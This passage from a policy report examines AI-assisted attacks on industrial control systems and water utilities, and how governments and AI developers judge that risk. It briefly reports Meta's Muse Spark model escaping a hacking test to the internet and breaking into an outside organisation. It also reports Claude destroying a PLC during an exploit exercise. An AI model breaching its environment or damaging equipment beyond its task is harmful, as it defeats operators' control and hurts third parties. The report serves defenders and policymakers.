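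|---|---|
| The three most successful | About 90% |
| Three others that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| The strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| The strongest US open-weight model | 5.2% |

Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't repeat the test or tell how recently planning improved. The company also sells OT security. On the other hand, it used a simple setup, and Thomas thinks better supporting software would have raised the scores. The main limitation is that the test covered only planning. An attacker who follows a good plan can still get stuck at a login page, as happened in Monterrey.

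Forescout, another security company, used Claude to produce an exploit that worked on a real PLC. Its researchers already had an exploit for one model of PLC and asked Claude to adapt it to a similar model, which they had in the laboratory. Claude succeeded, but only after the researchers had steered it away from dead ends and helped it understand the device's built-in software. The final stage took 8 hours 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74, compared with Wieczorek's estimate of "$3 and three minutes" for a one-off effort against obscure equipment.

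Once the exploit worked, Claude made two useful versions of it within 12 minutes. The researchers then asked for a program to control the PLC remotely, and one of Claude's attempts destroyed the device.

Forescout acknowledges that the same researcher could have adapted the exploit faster and more cheaply without AI. In that case, AI did not help an expert, and may have hindered one, while a novice could not have given Claude the corrections it needed. This finding may not hold for more capable models. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 for the hardest part, and that model completed an average of 16 steps of The Last Ones, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview.

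AISI's "Cooling Tower" range simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it in April 2026, and so did GPT-5.5. Both got stuck on the IT steps, so the failures revealed little about their ability with industrial equipment. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. This is the best evidence that a model can get from a foothold in a network to a simulated industrial target without human help. As with The Last Ones, the range had no active defenders and the model began with access. The range also had no operators who could notice a strange reading and switch to manual control.

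A real plant has operators, safety devices and many undocumented peculiarities, so success in Cooling Tower may not carry over. Forescout thinks that, for now, most attackers will choose something easier because attacks on PLC software are difficult and costly.

But some groups are already gathering the knowledge they would need. Dragos reported that a group it calls KAMACITE scanned "entire control loops" in the United States between March and July 2025, according to SecurityBrief US. Control loops are the linked sensors, controllers and equipment that keep a process steady. Dragos also said that ELECTRUM, a group it links to the 2016 attack on Ukraine's grid, had deliberately tried to affect equipment at Polish energy sites. Dragos did not say that either group used AI for this, but a model that reads technical documents quickly would be most useful to a group that has already collected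 them.

Attackers may also be able to disrupt a plant without understanding it. SANS, a security training organisation, found that some defenders had concentrated on protecting controllers and overlooked the computers that operators use to see and manage the process. When those computers fail, operations suffer even if every controller is intact. Similarly, when Claude accidentally destroyed the PLC, the researchers lost the chance of lasting control, but an attacker who only wanted to stop a pump would have succeeded.

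### Defenders cannot adapt as fast

*Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026), an article the equipment maker Siemens Energy contributed to POWER Magazine, says AI can exploit a vulnerability in 15 minutes, while utilities take months to recover. These figures aren't directly comparable, because recovery begins only after an attack has succeeded. It would be fairer to compare how long attackers take to exploit a flaw with how long defenders take to remove it, and AI can shorten both times.

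The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to test how well software could remove flaws without human help. The organisers planted flaws in copies of real open-source programs. Each team built a system that combined language models with older tools, such as programs that feed software millions of odd inputs until it fails. The system had to prove that a flaw was real by triggering it, then write a patch that fixed it without breaking the program. Patches earned more points than discoveries, and speed and accuracy also counted. Teams could not help their systems during the scored round.

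In August 2025 DARPA announced that the seven finalists' systems had found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11. The average task cost about $152, and a patch took 45 minutes on average, far less time than most human repair work. However, the systems could read the programs' source code, which buyers of industrial equipment seldom have.

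The finalists agreed to release their systems as open-source software, and DARPA offered further prizes for using them on software that infrastructure depends on. Defenders have since adopted general-purpose models for similar work. In a two-week exercise, AISI used these models to find and fix several real problems in a test version of its cloud platform. Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026) reports that US officials use AI to find vulnerabilities in the grid and model how critical systems depend on one another.

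AI can also speed up the testing of defences. In summer 2025 the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory had Claude recreate attacks on a model of a water treatment plant, so that defenders could find weaknesses and check whether their changes worked. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* gives the laboratory's estimate that this took three hours instead of several weeks. Wieczorek thinks AI agents may also make it affordable for security companies to design protection for rare equipment, such as a system with only 12 copies in the world.

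Model developers can give defenders a head start. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI offered vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refuses fewer security requests, days after delaying the more capable Astra because of its hacking ability. This helps only defenders who can act before similar models become widely available.

Many operators of OT cannot install patches quickly, and AI has sped up this stage less than finding flaws and writing patches. The manufacturer may first need to confirm that a PLC will work with the patch, and the operator may have to wait for a planned shutdown, which at some plants comes once a year. Older devices may never get a patch. Sabin adds that many operators lack staff and money, and that testing or upgrading a system can itself interrupt an essential service. Even looking for flaws is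 risky, because a security scan can crash a device. SimSpace's *Critical infrastructure cybersecurity* points out that crashing a PLC that controls a chemical dose is a safety incident, while crashing an office computer is only an inconvenience.

### Exposure time in IT and OT

A simple calculation shows how differently faster attacks affect IT and OT. Suppose that a flaw becomes public today. Let $P$ be the number of days until the operator installs a patch, and $X$ the number of days until attackers have a working exploit. The operator's exposure in days is

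$$E = \max(0,\; P - X)$$

The figures below are invented for illustration.

| System | Days to patch | Days to exploit, before and with AI | Days of exposure, before and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT, patched after two weeks | 14 | 10, then 1 | 4, then 13 |
| OT, patched once a year | 365 | 30, then 1 | 335, then 364 |

Exposure more than triples in IT and rises by about 9% in OT. The OT operator was already exposed for most of the year, so attackers gain little from arriving a month earlier.

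Expertise can matter much more than speed in the OT case. Suppose only two groups could exploit the flaw before AI, and AI raises that number to 20. If AI made exploits faster but left only two groups able to use them, the number of groups multiplied by days of exposure would rise from 670 to 728. If it added the 18 groups without making anyone faster, the product would rise to 6,700. Forescout's finding that Claude still needed an expert's help is therefore more reassuring for OT than any figure for how quickly a model works, but it is also the finding that better models are most likely to overturn.

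The calculation also implies different remedies. An IT department that used AI to cut its patching time from 14 days to 3 would be exposed for 2 days, fewer than before attackers had AI. A water utility that patched twice a year instead of once would still be exposed for about six months. It would gain more by taking its PLCs off the internet, which puts them out of direct reach of most attackers whether or not a patch exists. That would also have stopped the July lockouts. AI may therefore help well-run IT departments as much as it helps their attackers, while utilities with exposed, rarely patched equipment fall behind. The NCSC also predicts this divide.

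## How governments and AI companies assess the threat

Official documents on AI and infrastructure differ on what the danger is. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published two in 2024 that mostly advise organisations that build or install AI. The NCSC's assessments and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* assess what attackers can do with AI. AI developers' frameworks, such as Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, govern how the companies release their models. Only two of the documents compared here bind infrastructure operators, the EU's AI Act and its network security directive NIS2, and neither is mainly about attackers who use AI.

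| Document | What it treats as the risk | Likelihood or harm | Who should act | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DHS guidelines and roles framework | Attackers' AI, attacks on AI systems, AI that fails | Estimates neither | Operators, AI developers, cloud companies and others | No |
| NCSC assessments | AI that makes intrusions easier and more frequent | Likelihood, in fixed terms | Mainly organisations that defend networks | No |
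| International AI Safety Report | Misuse and failure of general-purpose AI | Reviews evidence, without probabilities | Policymakers | No |
| AI Act, high-risk rules | AI safety components that fail or that someone manipulates | Sorts uses by risk | Suppliers and users of the AI | Yes, from December 2027 |
| NIS2 | Any threat to an operator's networks | Operators assess their own | Mostly medium and large operators | Yes, through national law |
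| Meta's framework | Models that make catastrophic attacks much easier | Sets a minimum level of harm | Meta | Only by Meta's own choice |

### United States

Under the DHS guidelines of April 2024, operators should govern, map, measure and manage the risks from attackers' AI as well as their own. These four functions come from a general framework by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure* explains that governing means making safety a priority across the organisation, and mapping means working out where it uses AI and what could go wrong there. Measuring means tracking the risks with repeatable methods, and managing means keeping controls in place. For example, a water utility whose model sets pump speeds might name a responsible manager, list the tanks those pumps fill, test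 what the model does when a sensor fails, and keep a manual override.

This mapping works better for the utility's own AI than for an attacker's. A utility that uses no AI has nothing to map, but an attacker can still use AI to write a script that attacks its PLCs.

In November 2024 DHS added a framework that divides responsibility for the safe and secure use of AI in critical infrastructure among five groups. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) summarises the main requests. Cloud and computing providers should check their suppliers and manage vulnerabilities. AI developers should test for flaws and support independent assessment of models that pose heightened risks to infrastructure. Owners and operators should secure the AI they deploy and tell the public how they use it. DHS also asked civil society groups to help with research and standards, and public bodies to use AI responsibly and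 support good practice through regulation. Following the framework is voluntary, and Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2024) noted that no comprehensive regulation existed to back it up.

The April guidelines drew on assessments that the federal agency responsible for each infrastructure sector had sent to DHS in January 2024. The agencies consistently expected attackers to use AI to expand and improve their existing methods, which is close to what investigators have since found. In a related report, the Department of Energy sorted the dangers into unintended failures, attacks on AI, hostile uses of AI and tampering with the AI supply chain. The Treasury also published a report, based on 42 interviews about AI and cybersecurity in finance. It was more concerned about a gap between large banks, which can build their own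 AI systems, and small ones, which often lack the staff and data to do so.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found serious gaps in the January assessments. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) checked 17 of them, covering 16 sectors and election infrastructure, for six basic activities, including identifying risks, evaluating their level and matching a remedy to each. None fully covered all six, and none combined the probability of an event with the harm it would do, so no agency could fully match remedies to risks. A utility can't use a list of threats without either number to decide whether to spend its money on replacing old modems or on testing its forecasting model. The agencies had only 90 days, and DHS hadn't asked them for everything GAO looked for. GAO didn't say which faults belonged to which sector, such as energy or finance.

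In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that required agencies to repeat these assessments every year. DHS also ended the memberships of its advisory committees that month, including the board that helped write the roles framework. A 2021 law still requires the agencies to assess risks to their sectors, though it doesn't single out AI. The government has paused a 2024 presidential memorandum on infrastructure security while it reviews the policy. As of February 2026, GAO still listed its recommendation as open, and DHS expected to finish the work by 31 March 2027. The attempt to estimate the size of the risk has stalled, but technical advice has continued. Operators can still use the voluntary documents, and CISA published guidance on AI in OT in December 2025.

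### The UK's forecasts

The NCSC attaches probabilities to its judgements, which makes them easier to check. Its terms come from a scale that UK intelligence analysts share.

| Date | Judgement | Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | AI will increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years | Almost certain | 95–100% |
| January 2024 | Only attackers with good data, expertise and resources will make sophisticated use of AI | Highly likely | 80–90% |
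| May 2025 | A divide will open between systems that keep pace with AI and many that do not | Almost certain | 95–100% |
| May 2025 | Critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences lag | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| May 2025 | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks will appear by 2027 | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| June 2026 | Attackers will use AI against known flaws in legacy technology in UK infrastructure by 2028 | Highly likely | 80–90% |

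NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, also rated how much AI would help three classes of attacker at each stage of an intrusion. Novices would gain most in phishing and other deception. The lowest ratings were for lateral movement (getting from one machine to others inside a network), where states and organised criminals would gain little and novices nothing. Those ratings now look too low. Before the two years covered by the assessment were over, Anthropic had caught a state group whose AI did most of the work of its intrusions, and the Monterrey attacker had begun using Claude.

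The NCSC had expected sophisticated uses of AI to depend on attackers having their own training data, such as a state's collection of malware. Instead, attackers rented or downloaded general models that were already capable enough. The NCSC had also considered this a realistic possibility as better models spread.

The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, said it was highly likely that AI would add to the threat to infrastructure by speeding up attacks on known flaws, particularly in poorly secured operational technology (OT). Its best-known forecast concerns attacks that are fully automated, end-to-end and advanced, and it has held up better for some of those three features than for others.

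The NCSC explained "fully automated" by adding that skilled attackers would need to stay involved, as they have in the documented campaigns. But in August 2026 Meta disclosed that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the internet during a hacking test and broken into an outside organisation, according to a letter to the company from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). The attack resulted from a misconfiguration, and nobody directed or intended it. The incident is therefore weak evidence of what criminals can do, but it is now hard to maintain that a model always needs a person to guide it through a break-in.

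AI agents have done most of the work in some attacks that copied data from real networks. In AISI's Zero Energy range, OpenAI's latest models completed a simulated attack of this kind on their own, from first entry to copying the data. The best-documented attempt to disrupt physical equipment, such as a pump, took place in Monterrey and got no further than a login page.

"Advanced" remains the most accurate part of the NCSC's assessment, although the NCSC didn't define it. If it means using new techniques, or succeeding against a hardened target whose staff are actively defending it, none of the documented attacks using AI clearly meets that standard. CISA found agentic offensive frameworks using familiar methods on familiar flaws, and nobody was responding to the alarms in Zero Energy.

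The forecast still stands for attacks that meet all three conditions, but it is less reassuring than it seems. "Unlikely" left roughly a one in three chance of such an attack, and the July lockouts disrupted water utilities even though they were not advanced. The NCSC's tone has also changed, and in December 2026 its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* warned that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

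The judgement about legacy technology (old equipment that may no longer get security updates) is closer to what has happened to utilities. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, announced it in a speech at the think tank RUSI in June 2026. ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks* quotes him as saying "highly likely". RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* has only "likely", which means 55–75% on the NCSC's scale, and adds that the attacks would be "at scale". Two months later, US agencies described attackers using AI to write scripts for known flaws in Siemens PLCs. This was roughly what the NCSC expected to happen in Britain by 2028, though the scale of the US activity is unknown and no physical effect was reported.

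The forecast is about whether attackers will use AI, so it could prove correct even if no attack causes a power cut. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make hostile groups faster and more efficient but will not fundamentally change their goals. RUSI reports that the NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting UK infrastructure and the organisations around it in the year to May 2026, and linked about 75% of them to states. The amount of disruption may depend largely on those states' goals.

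The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, was published in February 2026. It found that criminals and state-linked groups were using general-purpose AI, but that no one had reported an attack that was autonomous from start to finish. It left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more. The Muse Spark incident has since weakened the finding about autonomy, at least for break-ins to IT systems. It is still reasonable to be uncertain about who gains more overall, though that overall judgement can hide the difference between a company that patches in days and a utility that patches once a year.

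### European Union

The AI Act's high-risk rules apply to AI that serves as a safety component in running critical infrastructure, such as the supply of water, gas or electricity. According to Morrison Foerster, suppliers must assess and reduce the risks, keep records that make results traceable, and allow for human oversight. The AI must also withstand attempts to manipulate it. These rules don't restrain attackers who use AI against a utility that doesn't use AI itself. The Act's preamble excludes components that serve only cybersecurity, so the rules cover a model that monitors water pressure to prevent an accident but may not cover one that warns staff of intruders.

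These rules were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, including some medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

NIS2 is much more relevant to an ordinary intrusion. It requires operators in energy, transport, health, water and other sectors to manage their security risks, whether or not AI is involved. After a significant incident, they must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. Governments can fine the most important operators €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A utility locked out of its pumps would probably have to report the incident. However, the directive generally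 excludes organisations with fewer than 50 staff and modest turnover, unless a government decides that their failure would be serious enough to include them. Small water suppliers, which are often the least able to pay for security, may therefore be exempt.

AI may also strain the reporting system. In July, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (2026), warned in *ENISA's view on Cybersecurity in the Frontier AI Era* that national authorities could face more incidents at once than they can handle. One organisation's registered vulnerabilities rose from about 80 in the first quarter of 2025 to nearly 500 a year later, and then to about 500 a day once it used frontier AI tools, and someone has to check and repair each one. ENISA also expected open-weight models to match frontier models within 9 to 12 months. Kimi K3 managed one of AISI's tests sooner than that, though less reliably.

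ENISA's data shows that attackers are using AI more widely, but not how much difference it makes. According to Security Affairs' *Reading the ENISA Threat Landscape 2025 report*, the agency's 2025 report said that over 80% of phishing emails found between September 2024 and February 2025 reportedly used AI. The next edition, *ENISA Threat Landscape 2026* (ENISA, 2026), found that criminals, state groups and disinformation campaigns all continued to build AI into their work during 2025. Just over half of the recorded activity was attempts to overwhelm websites and other services with traffic, which seldom affect OT. The data also predates ARTEX. *European cyber security watchdog* (Kitson, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the agency rated the threat to the EU as "substantial".

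### Developers' thresholds

Many AI developers have promised to add safeguards when a model becomes dangerous enough. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 12 companies with such policies. Most of the policies set thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which the company must take further precautions. *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes an emerging consensus that these thresholds should cover AI that makes it easier to attack critical infrastructure.

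Meta's current framework, from April 2026, lists three catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity. In the first, AI greatly reduces the cost or difficulty of an attack that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. In the second, AI finds and reliably exploits critical unknown flaws in popular software, ones that would take expert teams a month or more to find. The third is fraud and extortion on a huge scale.

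Meta judges uplift by asking whether a model could "substantially contribute" to one of these outcomes. It compares what attackers could do with the model to what they could do without any frontier AI, so a model doesn't count as safe merely because a rival has released something similar. The outcome must also be "net new", meaning that attackers could not already achieve it at that scale, at that cost or with that level of skill using existing tools. Meta normally tests the model before adding safeguards, and gives it the software tools it would have in use. Meta's definitions don't put a number on "significantly less cost and/or time", which leaves a good deal to the company's judgement.

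Meta rates a model "high" risk if it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe after release. It restricts access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and releases it only once safeguards have reduced the risk to "moderate". A model is "critical" if continuing to develop it could itself contribute to a catastrophe, or if its release would uniquely enable one and Meta can't prevent that. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new framework more rigorous, but the commitment on critical models has become looser. Meta previously said it would "stop development" of a critical model whose risk it could not mitigate. Now it will continue only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", and Meta's own executives decide what is acceptable. The Muse Spark break-in also happened during testing, before the controls on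 release could have any effect.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) sets two thresholds for cyber capability. A model reaches "high" if it removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful in attacks. It reaches "critical" if it can attack hardened real-world systems with little or no human help. The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. By comparison, the attack on Change Healthcare cost its parent company about $3 billion.

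Thresholds like these are poorly suited to weakly defended utilities, because an attacker can change the password on an exposed PLC without a model that can beat a hardened network. Meta has partly addressed this by changing its framework, which used to describe an attack on a corporate network with best-practice protection and now refers to security typical for the kind of target. At a small waterworks, that may be very little. But the harm must still be catastrophic, and most attacks on small utilities fall far short of that. If AI let a group lock out 400 utilities instead of 20, and each spent $250,000 on recovery, the total cost would rise from $5 million to $100 million, which is still far below what OpenAI defines as severe harm.

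Testing models one at a time also misses how attackers combine them. The Monterrey attacker split the work between two companies' models, and ARTEX works with any model. A model that stays below its developer's threshold can do one part of an attack while another model does the rest.

Lowering the thresholds would hurt defenders. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) points out that the same abilities serve attack and defence, and that what counts as advanced keeps changing. A script that reads a PLC's memory, for example, is useful to both an attacker and the engineer who maintains the PLC. A threshold low enough to cover every model that could help with a crude attack on a water utility would cover nearly all current models, including those that utilities could use to find their own exposed equipment. Developers can instead watch for suspicious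 accounts and close them, as Anthropic did in the health care extortion case, but they can't do this when the attacker runs an open-weight model.
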